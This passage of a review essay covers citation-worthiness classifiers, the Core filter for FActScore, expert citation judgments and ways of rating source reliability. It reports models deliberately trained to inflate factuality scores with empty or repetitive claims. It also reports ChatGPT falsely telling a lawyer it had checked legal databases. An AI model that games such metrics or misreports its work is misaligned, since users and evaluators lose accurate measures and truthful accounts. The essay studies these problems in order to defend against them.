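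To see how far a model could exploit this weakness, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write bad biographies. They trained one version of each to write uninformative statements, and another to repeat easy facts and list alternatives where it was uncertain. They then scored the biographies with and without their filter, Core.

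| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies scored far higher than the ordinary biographies of a much more capable model. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, perhaps because a model must be able to generate a safe fact about a person before it can repeat one.

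Padding can even hide errors. The team took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the statements that FActScore had found to be supported, and added sentences from the models that produced padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core works between the splitting and the checking. It selects a set of claims in which no claim follows from another, so only one of the four statements about Collins can count. To decide which claims to keep, it gives each claim c a weight:

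weight(c) = −log P(c | what is obvious)

"What is obvious" is a list of statements that are very likely to be true of anything in the subject area. For a biography, the list might say that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A separate model estimates how probable a claim is, given the statements on the list. The claim's weight is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight. In the experiments, it also dropped claims that already followed from the list.

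The weights also stop a model from getting credit for covering every possibility. Suppose an answer states that a coin toss came up both heads and tails. If the software splits this into two claims, one is true and the other false, so the answer scores 50%. Core keeps a statement whole if its probability is lower than the product of its parts' probabilities. Here the statement has a probability of about zero and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Core keeps it whole and the answer scores 0. Without this rule, a model could also score 50% by naming two birthplaces for one person.

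In most subjects, scores for ordinary answers fell by less than five points under Core. Scores for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, while those for uninformative medical answers fell from 83.6% to 4.2%. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that Core prevents every way of gaming the score, and its results depend on how well its models detect whether one statement follows from another.

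A further problem is that Core measures how surprising a claim is, rather than whether it needs a citation. Surprising claims get a high weight and usually need support. But the advice to get emergency help for a baby who is struggling to breathe would probably get a low weight, despite the harm an error could do. A developer could use Core to deny credit for trivial claims while still checking every claim for errors.

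### Classifiers trained on Wikipedia's citations

Researchers studying which claims need a citation have mostly relied on Wikipedia, where editors have already made that decision for millions of sentences. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) first tried to find out why editors made these decisions. They examined the explanations attached to more than 200,000 "citation needed" tags, but editors often used the explanation field for other purposes, such as reporting a broken link. So the team drew up a list of reasons from Wikipedia's written rules in English, French and Italian and from the comments of 36 editors.

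The list gives eight reasons for citing a sentence: it contains a quotation, a statistic, a surprising or controversial claim, someone's opinion, a detail of someone's private life, a scientific claim, or a historical claim that is not common knowledge, or it needs a source for some other reason. The list also gives five reasons for leaving a citation out. Two of these are common knowledge and "other". The remaining three cover introductions, plot summaries and claims that the article has already cited. Readers can find the source elsewhere in these three cases, so uncited sentences on Wikipedia often make claims that are not obvious.

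Redi and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether a sentence needs a citation. They trained and tested it on 20,000 sentences from featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate as their best. Half of the sentences had a citation, and the other half came from paragraphs with none. The network's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90. Individual editors who judged sentences from featured articles scored 0.77. The editors recognised nearly all the cited sentences as needing a citation, but they also wanted citations for many of the uncited ones.

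This comparison favors the network over the editors. The editors judged highlighted sentences in unfamiliar articles, using an interface that encouraged quick decisions. An answer counted as correct if it matched whether the article cited a source for the sentence, so an editor who correctly spotted a missing citation was marked wrong.

The network could also use a sentence's position in the article. In featured articles, the feature most closely related to the need for a citation was whether the sentence was in the introduction, with a correlation of −0.62. The best verbal clues, such as the verbs "say" and "underline", had correlations of only about 0.11. A developer could not rely on position in a chatbot's answer, which has no introduction that summarises a longer, cited text. The network did fail outside Wikipedia when it marked most sentences from British and American political debates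 as needing no citation, including many that fact-checkers would want to verify.

Predicting why a claim needs a citation was harder still. The F1 score was about 0.6 for historical and scientific claims but only 0.04 for controversial ones, a particular focus of Wikipedia's policy. Redi and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of labelled examples.

Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) have since extended this work to 18 languages in a much larger study, *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*. They collected about five million sentences from high-quality articles, leaving out the introductions. For each language, they trained models on 5,000 sentences and tested them on 500, half of which counted as needing a citation, so guessing would be right half the time.

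| Model | English | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with examples | 80.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted with examples | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 71.3% |

The table gives the best average result for each of the two prompted models. Both did worse than much smaller models trained specifically for this task, including mBERT, a multilingual model from 2018. This finding is useful for a Wikipedia community with little money, although stronger general-purpose models have appeared since the experiments.

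The researchers also tried a longer prompt that listed Redi and colleagues' reasons for citing and not citing. Without examples, the longer prompt improved the prompted models' English results but slightly lowered their average accuracy across the languages. With examples, it lowered the average by about three points for both models. Written criteria helped less than examples of what editors do. This doesn't necessarily count against the criteria, because the test scores a model on predicting where editors put citations, even where the editors depart from their own rules.

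The study's main weakness is its labels. If any sentence in a paragraph has a citation, the study counts every sentence in that paragraph as needing one. This rule labels 98% of the English sentences as needing a citation, and gives an obvious sentence the same label as the statistic next to it. Many of the remaining 2% probably come from plot summaries, as do both of the paper's English examples of sentences that need no citation. A classifier could do well on the English test partly by learning to recognise plot summaries, which would help little in judging a health answer. In German, the best accuracy was only 66%. Quaremba and colleagues found that German editors sometimes put one citation at the end of several paragraphs that it supports, so the rule wrongly labels the earlier paragraphs as needing none.

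The researchers also tested the fine-tuned Llama model on ordinary articles, with about 100 sentences in each of six languages. Ordinary articles often lack citations they should have, so the researchers corrected the labels by hand, which they did for no other set. In English, 85 of the 99 sentences needed a citation. The model classified about 87% of them all correctly, while citing every sentence would have been right for about 86%. In the other five languages, the model was right for 65 to 72% of the sentences, and citing every sentence would have been right for 89 to 98%. The researchers had originally chosen equal numbers of cited and uncited sentences, so the proportions that needed a citation don't reflect how often sentences in ordinary articles need one.

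### Comparing models' choices with readers' choices

Wikipedia's citations show where editors add citations, which may differ from where readers want them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed participants two sentences at a time and asked which one should have a citation.

The sentences came from a collection of Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for problems. Ando and Harada sorted the flags into eight categories: missing information, errors copied from a source, doubtful or disputed statements, vagueness, bias, unsourced medical claims, jargon, and unclear writing. They drew 750 sentences from each category and made 3,000 pairs, each combining sentences from two different categories. Each pair went to one of 402 judges. To catch careless answers, they repeated two pairs in each batch and accepted only batches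 with consistent answers. After they removed pairs containing anything that wasn't a proper sentence, 2,596 remained.

The clearest result was that participants preferred to see medical claims cited over sentences from any other category, with shares ranging from 57% against jargon to 76% against vague sentences. Most of the other comparisons were close to even. With about 93 pairs for each combination of categories, chance alone could move a result by ten percentage points in either direction, so most of the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real preference.

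Participants chose statements that editors had called dubious or disputed in only about 49% of the comparisons that included them. Under Wikipedia's policy, a challenge is a reason to cite, but the participants apparently did not favour the challenged statements. They may have been unable to tell which ones these were.

Ando and Harada then gave the same choices to 11 language models. DeepSeek's chat model agreed with the participants most often, on 62.7% of pairs. Qwen Max agreed on 62.4%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 61.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 61.5% and GPT-5 on 61.2%. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, agreed on 50%, the same as chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

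The models also favoured different kinds of sentences. The figures below show how often participants and models chose each kind when it appeared in a pair.

| Kind of sentence | Participants | Furthest from participants | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "citation needed" | 58.7% | 74.8% (Llama 70B) | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% (Mistral Small) | 61.6% | 61.0% |
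| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 41.3% (Llama 70B) | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Every model except the smallest Llama chose "citation needed" sentences more often than the participants did. Ando and Harada think the models picked up this tendency from Wikipedia pages in their training data, where the tag is common. They treat it as a bias to correct. But experienced editors added those tags, often with the whole article in front of them, so the models may have judged better than the participants did.

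The models' under-selection of numbers is more worrying, because a wrong figure is easy to write and hard for a reader to notice. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched the participants. Ando and Harada's figure of 51.7% for names hardly supports their claim that people typically want citations for them, since indifference would produce 50%.

To see whether training could bring the models closer to people's choices, the researchers trained five models on about 1,200 pairs using direct preference optimization. This method makes the preferred option in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. On 1,288 other pairs, agreement with people's choices rose by 11.8% for the smallest Llama, 9.1% for the three-billion-parameter Llama and 9.7% for Mistral Large. It fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for the largest Llama.

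The average gain was 5.76% relative to each model's earlier score, which amounts to only about three percentage points. The smallest Llama would go from 50% to roughly 56%. Training helped most where there was most room for improvement, except that Mistral Large was already near 60%. Ando and Harada call the gains consistent, which is hard to reconcile with declines in two of the five models.

The 63% agreement is also hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Suppose that each participant had a 65% chance of choosing the sentence that most people would choose. Two participants would then agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55% of pairs, and a model that always gave the majority's choice would match a single participant only 65% of the time. In that case 63% would be nearly perfect, but it would be poor if people usually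 agree. Having five people judge even a few hundred of the pairs would have largely settled this.

A bigger limitation is that every sentence came from the set that editors had flagged. Participants compared doubtful sentences only with one another and never saw one like "babies often catch colds". They also had to choose one sentence from each pair, even if they thought that both or neither needed a citation. A model trained on these choices may learn to cite a medical claim before a vague one, but not which claims need no citation. Medical claims and numbers do seem worth citing first when space is short.

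### What experts would cite

An absolute judgment requires asking about one claim at a time. *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with 484 participants from 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The experts wrote questions from their own fields, such as how to treat a particular cancer or whether a court may consider illegally obtained evidence. They then judged each sentence of AI systems' answers, recording whether it was correct, whether it needed a citation, whether the cited evidence supported it, and whether they considered the source reliable.

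The experts thought only 17 to 22% of the sentences needed no citation. The average answer had about six sentences, so even a perfect classifier would remove only about one citation per answer. That benefit is small compared with the harm of wrongly exempting a dose or a legal deadline, so a model answering technical questions should probably cite by default. The share of exempt sentences may be larger in everyday conversation. The experts also had no reason to limit citations, because extra ones had no downside for them, and specialists may notice more that could be wrong.

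The systems, which date from 2023, often fell short of this standard. Those that searched first and then wrote an answer from the results left 18% of the citation-worthy sentences uncited. Others wrote the answer first and then looked for evidence. They attached a source to every sentence by design, but the sources supported the sentences less completely. Across all the systems, about 35% of the medical claims and 31% of the legal claims lacked complete support.

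Malaviya and colleagues also compared the experts' judgments with those of an automatic checker, which tested whether the cited evidence entailed the claim. When the checker found support, the experts agreed 88% of the time, but it found support for only 38% of the claims that the experts considered supported. In one example, the answer recommended calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, and the only support in the source was a statement that alkalis raise it. The expert accepted the citation, knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but the checker rejected it.

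Common knowledge matters even when a claim has a citation, because a passage often supports a claim only when combined with a fact that appears in neither. Someone then has to decide whether that fact is obvious enough to assume. Training the checker on the experts' judgments raised the share of supported claims it recognised to 91% but lowered its precision to 82%. It had learned to accept more of the steps that experts accept, but it also approved some claims by mistake.

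When the researchers used FActScore to look for false claims, with Google Search in place of Wikipedia, its F1 score was 0.92 for true claims but only 0.12 for false ones, so it missed most of the errors. A developer who used such a checker to decide which kinds of statement are safe to leave uncited would underestimate the risk. The experts' labels are a better starting point because they cover both correctness and the need for a citation. A developer could count how often the "no citation needed" sentences were wrong in each field, and use that error rate when deciding whether a citation is worth including. The estimates would be rough because only one expert judged each claim. However, the researchers checked 60 questions each from engineering and medicine themselves, and agreed with more than 85% of the experts' judgments on most of the properties.

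Sorting claims well is of limited use if the citations lead to poor pages. About 51% of the medical claims had sources that the experts did not rate as "reliable", though they considered some of these "somewhat reliable". The reliability of sources depended heavily on which collection of pages a system searched. Google Search produced more reliable sources than Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. One system using Sphere answered a question about breast cancer from a blog comment. GPT-4 without a search tool gave addresses at respectable sites such as the US National Institutes of Health, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim. The experts had to use their own standards, because the instructions asked only whether the evidence came from a website that they "would consider reliable".

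## What makes a source reliable

Malaviya and colleagues could let their experts decide what "reliable" meant, because each expert knew the field. Most labelers judge answers on subjects they have never studied, so they need a criterion. A source's reliability on a subject is how strongly its making a claim indicates that the claim is true. Probability theory makes this definition exact but does not supply the numbers, and most practical criteria are attempts to estimate them from things a reader can see.

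### How far a report should move belief

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true and then finds it on a website. The site would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and with probability 0.2 if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(true | published) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

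Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 300 would be true and 700 false. The site would publish 270 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones, so about 66% of the 410 published claims would be true.

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. Here it is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the reader multiplies the odds on the claim (0.3 to 0.7) by 4.5. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.02 would have the same effect, so a site that rarely covers a subject can still be a reliable source on it. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change the reader's odds, however respectable the site is.

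The ratio depends on the claim as well as the source. For example, a battery manufacturer's website will probably call its batteries the best on the market whether or not they are. Using invented numbers, suppose it does so with probability 0.99 if they are and 0.95 if they aren't. Its praise should then raise a reader's confidence only from 30% to 31%. The company is much less likely to announce falsely that its batteries can catch fire. It might announce this with probability 0.6 if they can and 0.001 if they can't, a ratio of 600, which would raise the reader's confidence from 30% to over 99%. A single trust score for the website would be too high for the praise or too low for the warning. A source's knowledge also varies by subject, so a cardiologist's blog may deserve a high ratio on heart drugs and a ratio near 1 on tax law.

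Even a good source cannot make every claim believable. If a source is 4.5 times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, its report raises the probability of a claim that starts at 1% to only about 4%. This is one reason for Wikipedia's rule that an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources.

### Judging the source by the claim

Readers seldom know the ratio in advance, but what the source has just said is one clue to it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses two formal models of this inference. In the model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. The table applies that model to a source the reader initially thinks is 70% likely to be reliable.

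| Probability of the claim beforehand | Probability that the source is reliable, afterwards | Probability of the claim, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 23% |
| 30% | 58% | 71% |
| 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 96% |

An implausible claim lowers trust in its source because a coin-flipper is more likely to make it than a truth-teller is. In the top row, the same calculation makes the claim more believable and the source much less so. A labeler who first lowered trust in the source to 19%, and then used that figure to judge the same claim, would count the claim's implausibility twice and give it a probability of 7% instead of 23%.

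The other model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. Such a source has a ratio below 1, so its report is evidence for the opposite of what it says. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another.

To test whether people reason like this, participants rated their belief in a claim or their trust in a speaker from 0 to 10. In one scenario, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. The first two experiments recruited volunteers largely through Lund University in Sweden. In these experiments, hearing a claim from a reliable speaker raised belief in it by an estimated 1.84 points, and hearing it from an unreliable speaker lowered belief by 0.72. An expected claim raised trust in the speaker by 0.45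 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12.

A replication with online workers confirmed most of this, but the drop in trust after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2 points, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. In the last experiment, 416 online workers rated a neutral claim after overhearing the same speaker say something else. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing when the earlier remark was expected, although nobody had asked them about reliability.

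The participants did not know that the unexpected claims were false. Before hearing who made them, they rated such claims at about 3 or 4 out of 10. Collins and colleagues warn that people who downgrade a source merely for saying something unexpected will discount opposing views, which can polarize a society. If labelers did the same, the reward model would learn their opinions. Lowering trust after an implausible claim is correct in principle, but the right amount depends on how well the labeler can judge plausibility, and labelers may judge it poorly on medical or historical questions. A more cautious rule would lower a site's score only after someone had checked the claim and found it false.

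### Whether trust needs independent grounds

The calculation starts from some initial trust in the source, and philosophers disagree about what justifies that trust. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people may rely on testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. He considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much insistence. Elizabeth Fricker defends a modern version of this view in "Against Gullibility" (1994), arguing that a hearer should monitor each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence rather than presume that the speaker is trustworthy.

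Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, he argued, small children would be the most skeptical people, but they are the most credulous. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), accused Hume of circular reasoning. People have personally checked only a tiny share of the reports they believe, so their "experience" that testimony is usually right consists mostly of other people's testimony. Fricker replies that the hearer only has to justify trusting this speaker on this occasion, not testimony in general.

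Anyone who scores web pages has to decide whether to trust a page from an unknown site by default. On Reid's view, the scorer should give the page some trust and withdraw it if warning signs appear, whereas on Fricker's, the scorer should trust the page only once there is evidence that it is reliable. Reid was describing human conversation, in which lying usually takes some effort and a liar risks exposure. Neither is true of a page that a marketing firm or a text generator can produce in seconds, so Fricker's rule seems better for unknown sites. Coady's point still applies, though, because anyone investigating an unknown site has to trust some other site to do it.

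### A novice choosing between experts

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a person who knows nothing about a subject could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence that person could use. The table also relates each kind to the two probabilities in the formula.

| Evidence | Why it bears on reliability | How it can mislead |
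|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other | Someone defending a false claim should have more trouble with objections | A skilled debater can win in front of people who cannot check the premises |
| Agreement from other experts | Many people are unlikely to make the same mistake separately | They may not have judged separately |
| Credentials and appraisals by people who assess experts | Training should make errors rarer | The assessors may share the errors |
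| Interests and biases | A paid advocate might make the claim even if it were false | An interested expert can be right |
| Track record | Past results estimate the ratio directly | A novice can check only some of them |

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of reliability. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next solar eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. After enough successes, the novice has reason to trust the astronomer on matters the novice cannot check. Few statements in a typical answer can be tested this way, so most working criteria rely on credentials, reputation and interests instead.

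### Why these checks work badly on chatbots

A reader might try similar checks on the model rather than its sources. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes five strategies people use to assess claims they find online, and argues that chatbots undermine all five to some extent.

One argument against accepting a claim on a chatbot's authority is that the chatbot has only a model of how people talk and no concern for whether its statements are true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had double-checked legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

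Expert-sounding style is some evidence of knowledge in a human writer, because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics too. But a language model learns the style whether or not it learns the physics. Checking whether an answer is plausible helps a reader reject absurd ones, but it gives little reason to accept the rest, because a model uses the same tone for guesses and confident statements. Comparing answers from several chatbots, or several answers from one, is little better than relying on a single answer.

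Magnus uses the term calibration for testing a source on what one already knows before trusting it on the rest. He asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and its answer could be quite good. He then asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though it had said it had no information when asked about the thesis without the preceding conversation. Calibration makes sense with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did, but a reader can infer little from a chatbot's success on one topic about its reliability on the next.

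Sincerity and concern for the truth matter less than Magnus suggests. A thermometer has neither, but its reading is good evidence because it varies with the temperature. Magnus accepts something similar when he believes an online shop's notice that a product is out of stock. His stronger argument is that a chatbot has no stable error rate. The rate changes with the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and the developer may alter the model between visits. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model that answered without looking up sources, so they don't show how often current systems fail.

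Citations solve part of the problem by letting readers apply the ordinary strategies to the cited page. The model still needs some rule for choosing sources, because readers cannot apply those strategies to the pages it passed over.

### Wikipedia's editors and Google's raters

Under Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, editors should consider the work, its author and its publisher. They should prefer published sources with a reputation for checking facts, because that reputation suggests that errors are rare. Reliability also depends on the statement being supported. An editor may cite a company's own website for plain facts about the company, but not for self-serving claims. A reputation can mislead when it is out of date, or when a careful publisher prints something outside its usual field.

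Wikipedia's editors also keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, with grades such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". They deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017, meaning that editors should generally avoid citing it. An outlet's grade can vary by subject. In 2022, editors downgraded Fox News on politics and science but not on other news. These grades record what volunteers concluded from past discussions. Sources that nobody has argued about, including many excellent specialist journals, may have no entry, so a developer who used the list to score sources would have to avoid treating a missing entry as a bad mark.

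Google hires people to assess search results using a public handbook, the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. Their ratings help Google decide whether a change to its software improves the results, but do not directly affect any page's ranking. Raters consider the creator's experience, expertise and authoritativeness, and above all whether the page is trustworthy. The handbook gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if its creator is highly experienced and expert at running scams.

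Raters research a site's reputation by searching for what independent sources write about it. They also apply stricter standards to pages that could damage someone's health, finances or safety. Raters are again inferring accuracy from reputation, which favors organizations prominent enough for others to have written about them. A good rating for a page also doesn't guarantee that the particular sentence a model quotes is true.

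### Checklists and lateral reading

Librarians and teachers have often given students a checklist for judging sources, such as the well-known CRAAP test from California State University, Chico, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students who use such a list often look for a recent date, a named author with qualifications, references and a respectable domain. These are easy to see, but the owner of a misleading site can easily provide them.

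In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500 members. Its article advised schools against anti-bullying programs that single out particular groups.

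Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians could not decide, and 60% of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers' conclusions about the College's site scored an average of 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.7 for the historians' and 0.16 for the students'.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, opened new browser tabs and searched for information about the organization. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Most of the others stayed on the site and read "vertically", noticing its official-looking logo, its tidy layout and the doctor's name on the article. One student took the ".org" address as a sign of possible government funding. Seven of the historians commented on the references, most of which were to refereed journals, and took them as a reason to trust the article. That should worry anyone who trains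 a model to cite, because genuine references made a one-sided article look more reliable to professional scholars.

Rieh and Danielson's research review, *Credibility*, defines credibility as a quality that people perceive in a source. It describes a scheme by B. J. Fogg and colleagues that separates surface credibility, based on simple inspection, from reputed credibility, based on what third parties report. The historians and students mostly judged surface credibility, while people who read laterally judge reputed credibility instead.

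In a second task, participants examined minimumwage.com, a site arguing that higher minimum wages raise prices and cost jobs. The site presents itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute, but both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All the fact-checkers discovered the firm's role, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students.

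The groups were small, and both tasks suited lateral reading because they used sites that did not disclose something an outside search would reveal. The researchers also scored how well participants identified the organizations rather than whether the articles were true. A lobbying firm can publish correct wage figures, so knowing who paid for them is a reason to check the figures but does not show that they are wrong.

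Lateral reading also depends on the search results. One historian who searched clumsily for minimumwage.com got a full page of results from the organization she was investigating. A fact-checker investigating the College relied on its Wikipedia entry, which drew on a newspaper and two advocacy groups. If outside sources are wrong or hostile, a lateral reader will probably repeat their judgment. A search may also find nothing about a little-known site.

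Language models can now do some of this work. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) reports on two public competitions for systems that help people read news laterally. In the 2025 competition, experts spent hours researching each of 30 articles and listed the questions a careful reader should ask, weighted by importance. The best system's questions covered only about 35% of that weighted list on average. Finding documents for a question was comparatively easy. Systems did better on articles that named many people and organizations, which gave them something obvious to ask about, and worse when only outside research would reveal the problem. In the 2024 competition, the models' lists of questions were also more alike than the human experts' lists.

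The best of the written reports covered 23% of the weighted answers and contradicted about 1%. The systems therefore failed mainly by leaving information out, which a user is unlikely to notice. A model trained to vet sources in this way might describe a website accurately but omit who owns it.

### What AI developers tell their models

Developers have published little about how their models should choose sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on intended model behavior first released in 2024, tells the assistant to describe significant perspectives on a disputed topic, particularly those that reliable sources support. The 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models recommends skepticism toward low-quality or unreliable websites, but allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty. In both cases, the model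 has to infer which sources are reliable from what it learned in training. Two models could therefore follow the same instruction and choose different sources, and an outsider would have trouble proving either wrong.

xAI published a more definite rule in July 2025, in the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok. They told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to look for sources representing all sides. The cue here is the kind of publisher, and the model infers bias from it without looking at the outlet's record. This could reduce reliance on slanted commentary, but it treats a careful newspaper's analysis and a propaganda site's as equally suspect.

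### Ratings of news sites

Companies and nonprofit groups also sell or publish reliability scores. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, and the company lists AI providers among its users. Its analysts apply nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that a site scoring below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable.

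NewsGuard's total score combines accuracy with transparency. Under its published weights, a site earns 22 points for avoiding repeated false content and a combined 25 for naming its owner, labeling advertisements, and identifying its editors and writers. In principle, a site could therefore lose all 22 points for falsehoods and still score 78 out of 100. It would probably lose other points as well, but a developer who cares mainly about truth might prefer to use the scores for individual criteria instead of the total.

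According to *Decoding the News Media Diet of Disinformation Spreaders*, Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used service, rates a whole site after reviewing several of its headlines and stories. A model can rely on this rating for another article only if that article resembles the sample.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites to find out whether such raters agree. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table gives some of the paper's examples on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The last column comes from an earlier collection by Lasser and colleagues.

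| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Lasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

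The raters mostly agree about which sites are better, but not about how good each one is. If a developer applied NewsGuard's cutoff of 0.60 to every column, Fox News would pass with Ad Fontes and fail with the other four. The same cutoff would reject 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the fact-checkers' 60 sites were mostly poor. Using the ratings to rank sites is safer than applying one service's cutoff to another's scores.

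Some of the low correlations probably come from how the researchers handled the sixth set, the Iffy index. It lists only unreliable sites, so they gave every unlisted site the top score. One unlisted site was whatdoesitmean.com, which three other raters scored between 0 and 0.11.

Lin and colleagues filled the gaps in each set of ratings with estimates and combined the results into a single score, which captured 68% of the variation. Averaging reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve any bias the raters share, and that no site publishes work of uniform quality. Poor sites often reprint Associated Press stories, so judging articles by a site-level score would wrongly reject accurate ones.

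*Consensus Credibility Scores*, by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback, covers 24,000 sites across more than 100 countries. One input is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and Science Feedback gave every university on it the maximum score. That is a reasonable guess about published research, but the ranking measures academic excellence, not the accuracy of web pages, and a university's website may also contain press releases, course notes and student projects.

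### The charge of bias

Conservative critics in the United States say that these ratings penalize conservative outlets. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple accusing NewsGuard of helping to censor conservative views. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that it gives both high and low scores to outlets on the left and the right. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, makes a similar complaint about its source list, which he considers politically slanted. In 2025 he called for the list to be abolished.

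Agreement between raters does not rule out political bias, since people with the same politics would tend to agree. The combined scores do show that the penalties fall on both sides. Lin and colleagues report 0.30 for Breitbart, 0.47 for the Daily Caller and 0.53 for Fox News on the right, and 0.41 for Daily Kos, 0.46 for Raw Story and 0.54 for Common Dreams on the left. But these few sites are not enough to show that the two sides are treated equally. Even equal averages would not show that, because one side's outlets may actually make more errors.

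Better evidence comes from raters with different politics. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When they gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This makes it unlikely that the fact-checkers' ranking simply reflects their party. The result is weaker evidence about close calls between established outlets, because including obvious hoax sites makes a high correlation fairly easy to get. Pennycook and Rand are also among Lin's coauthors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

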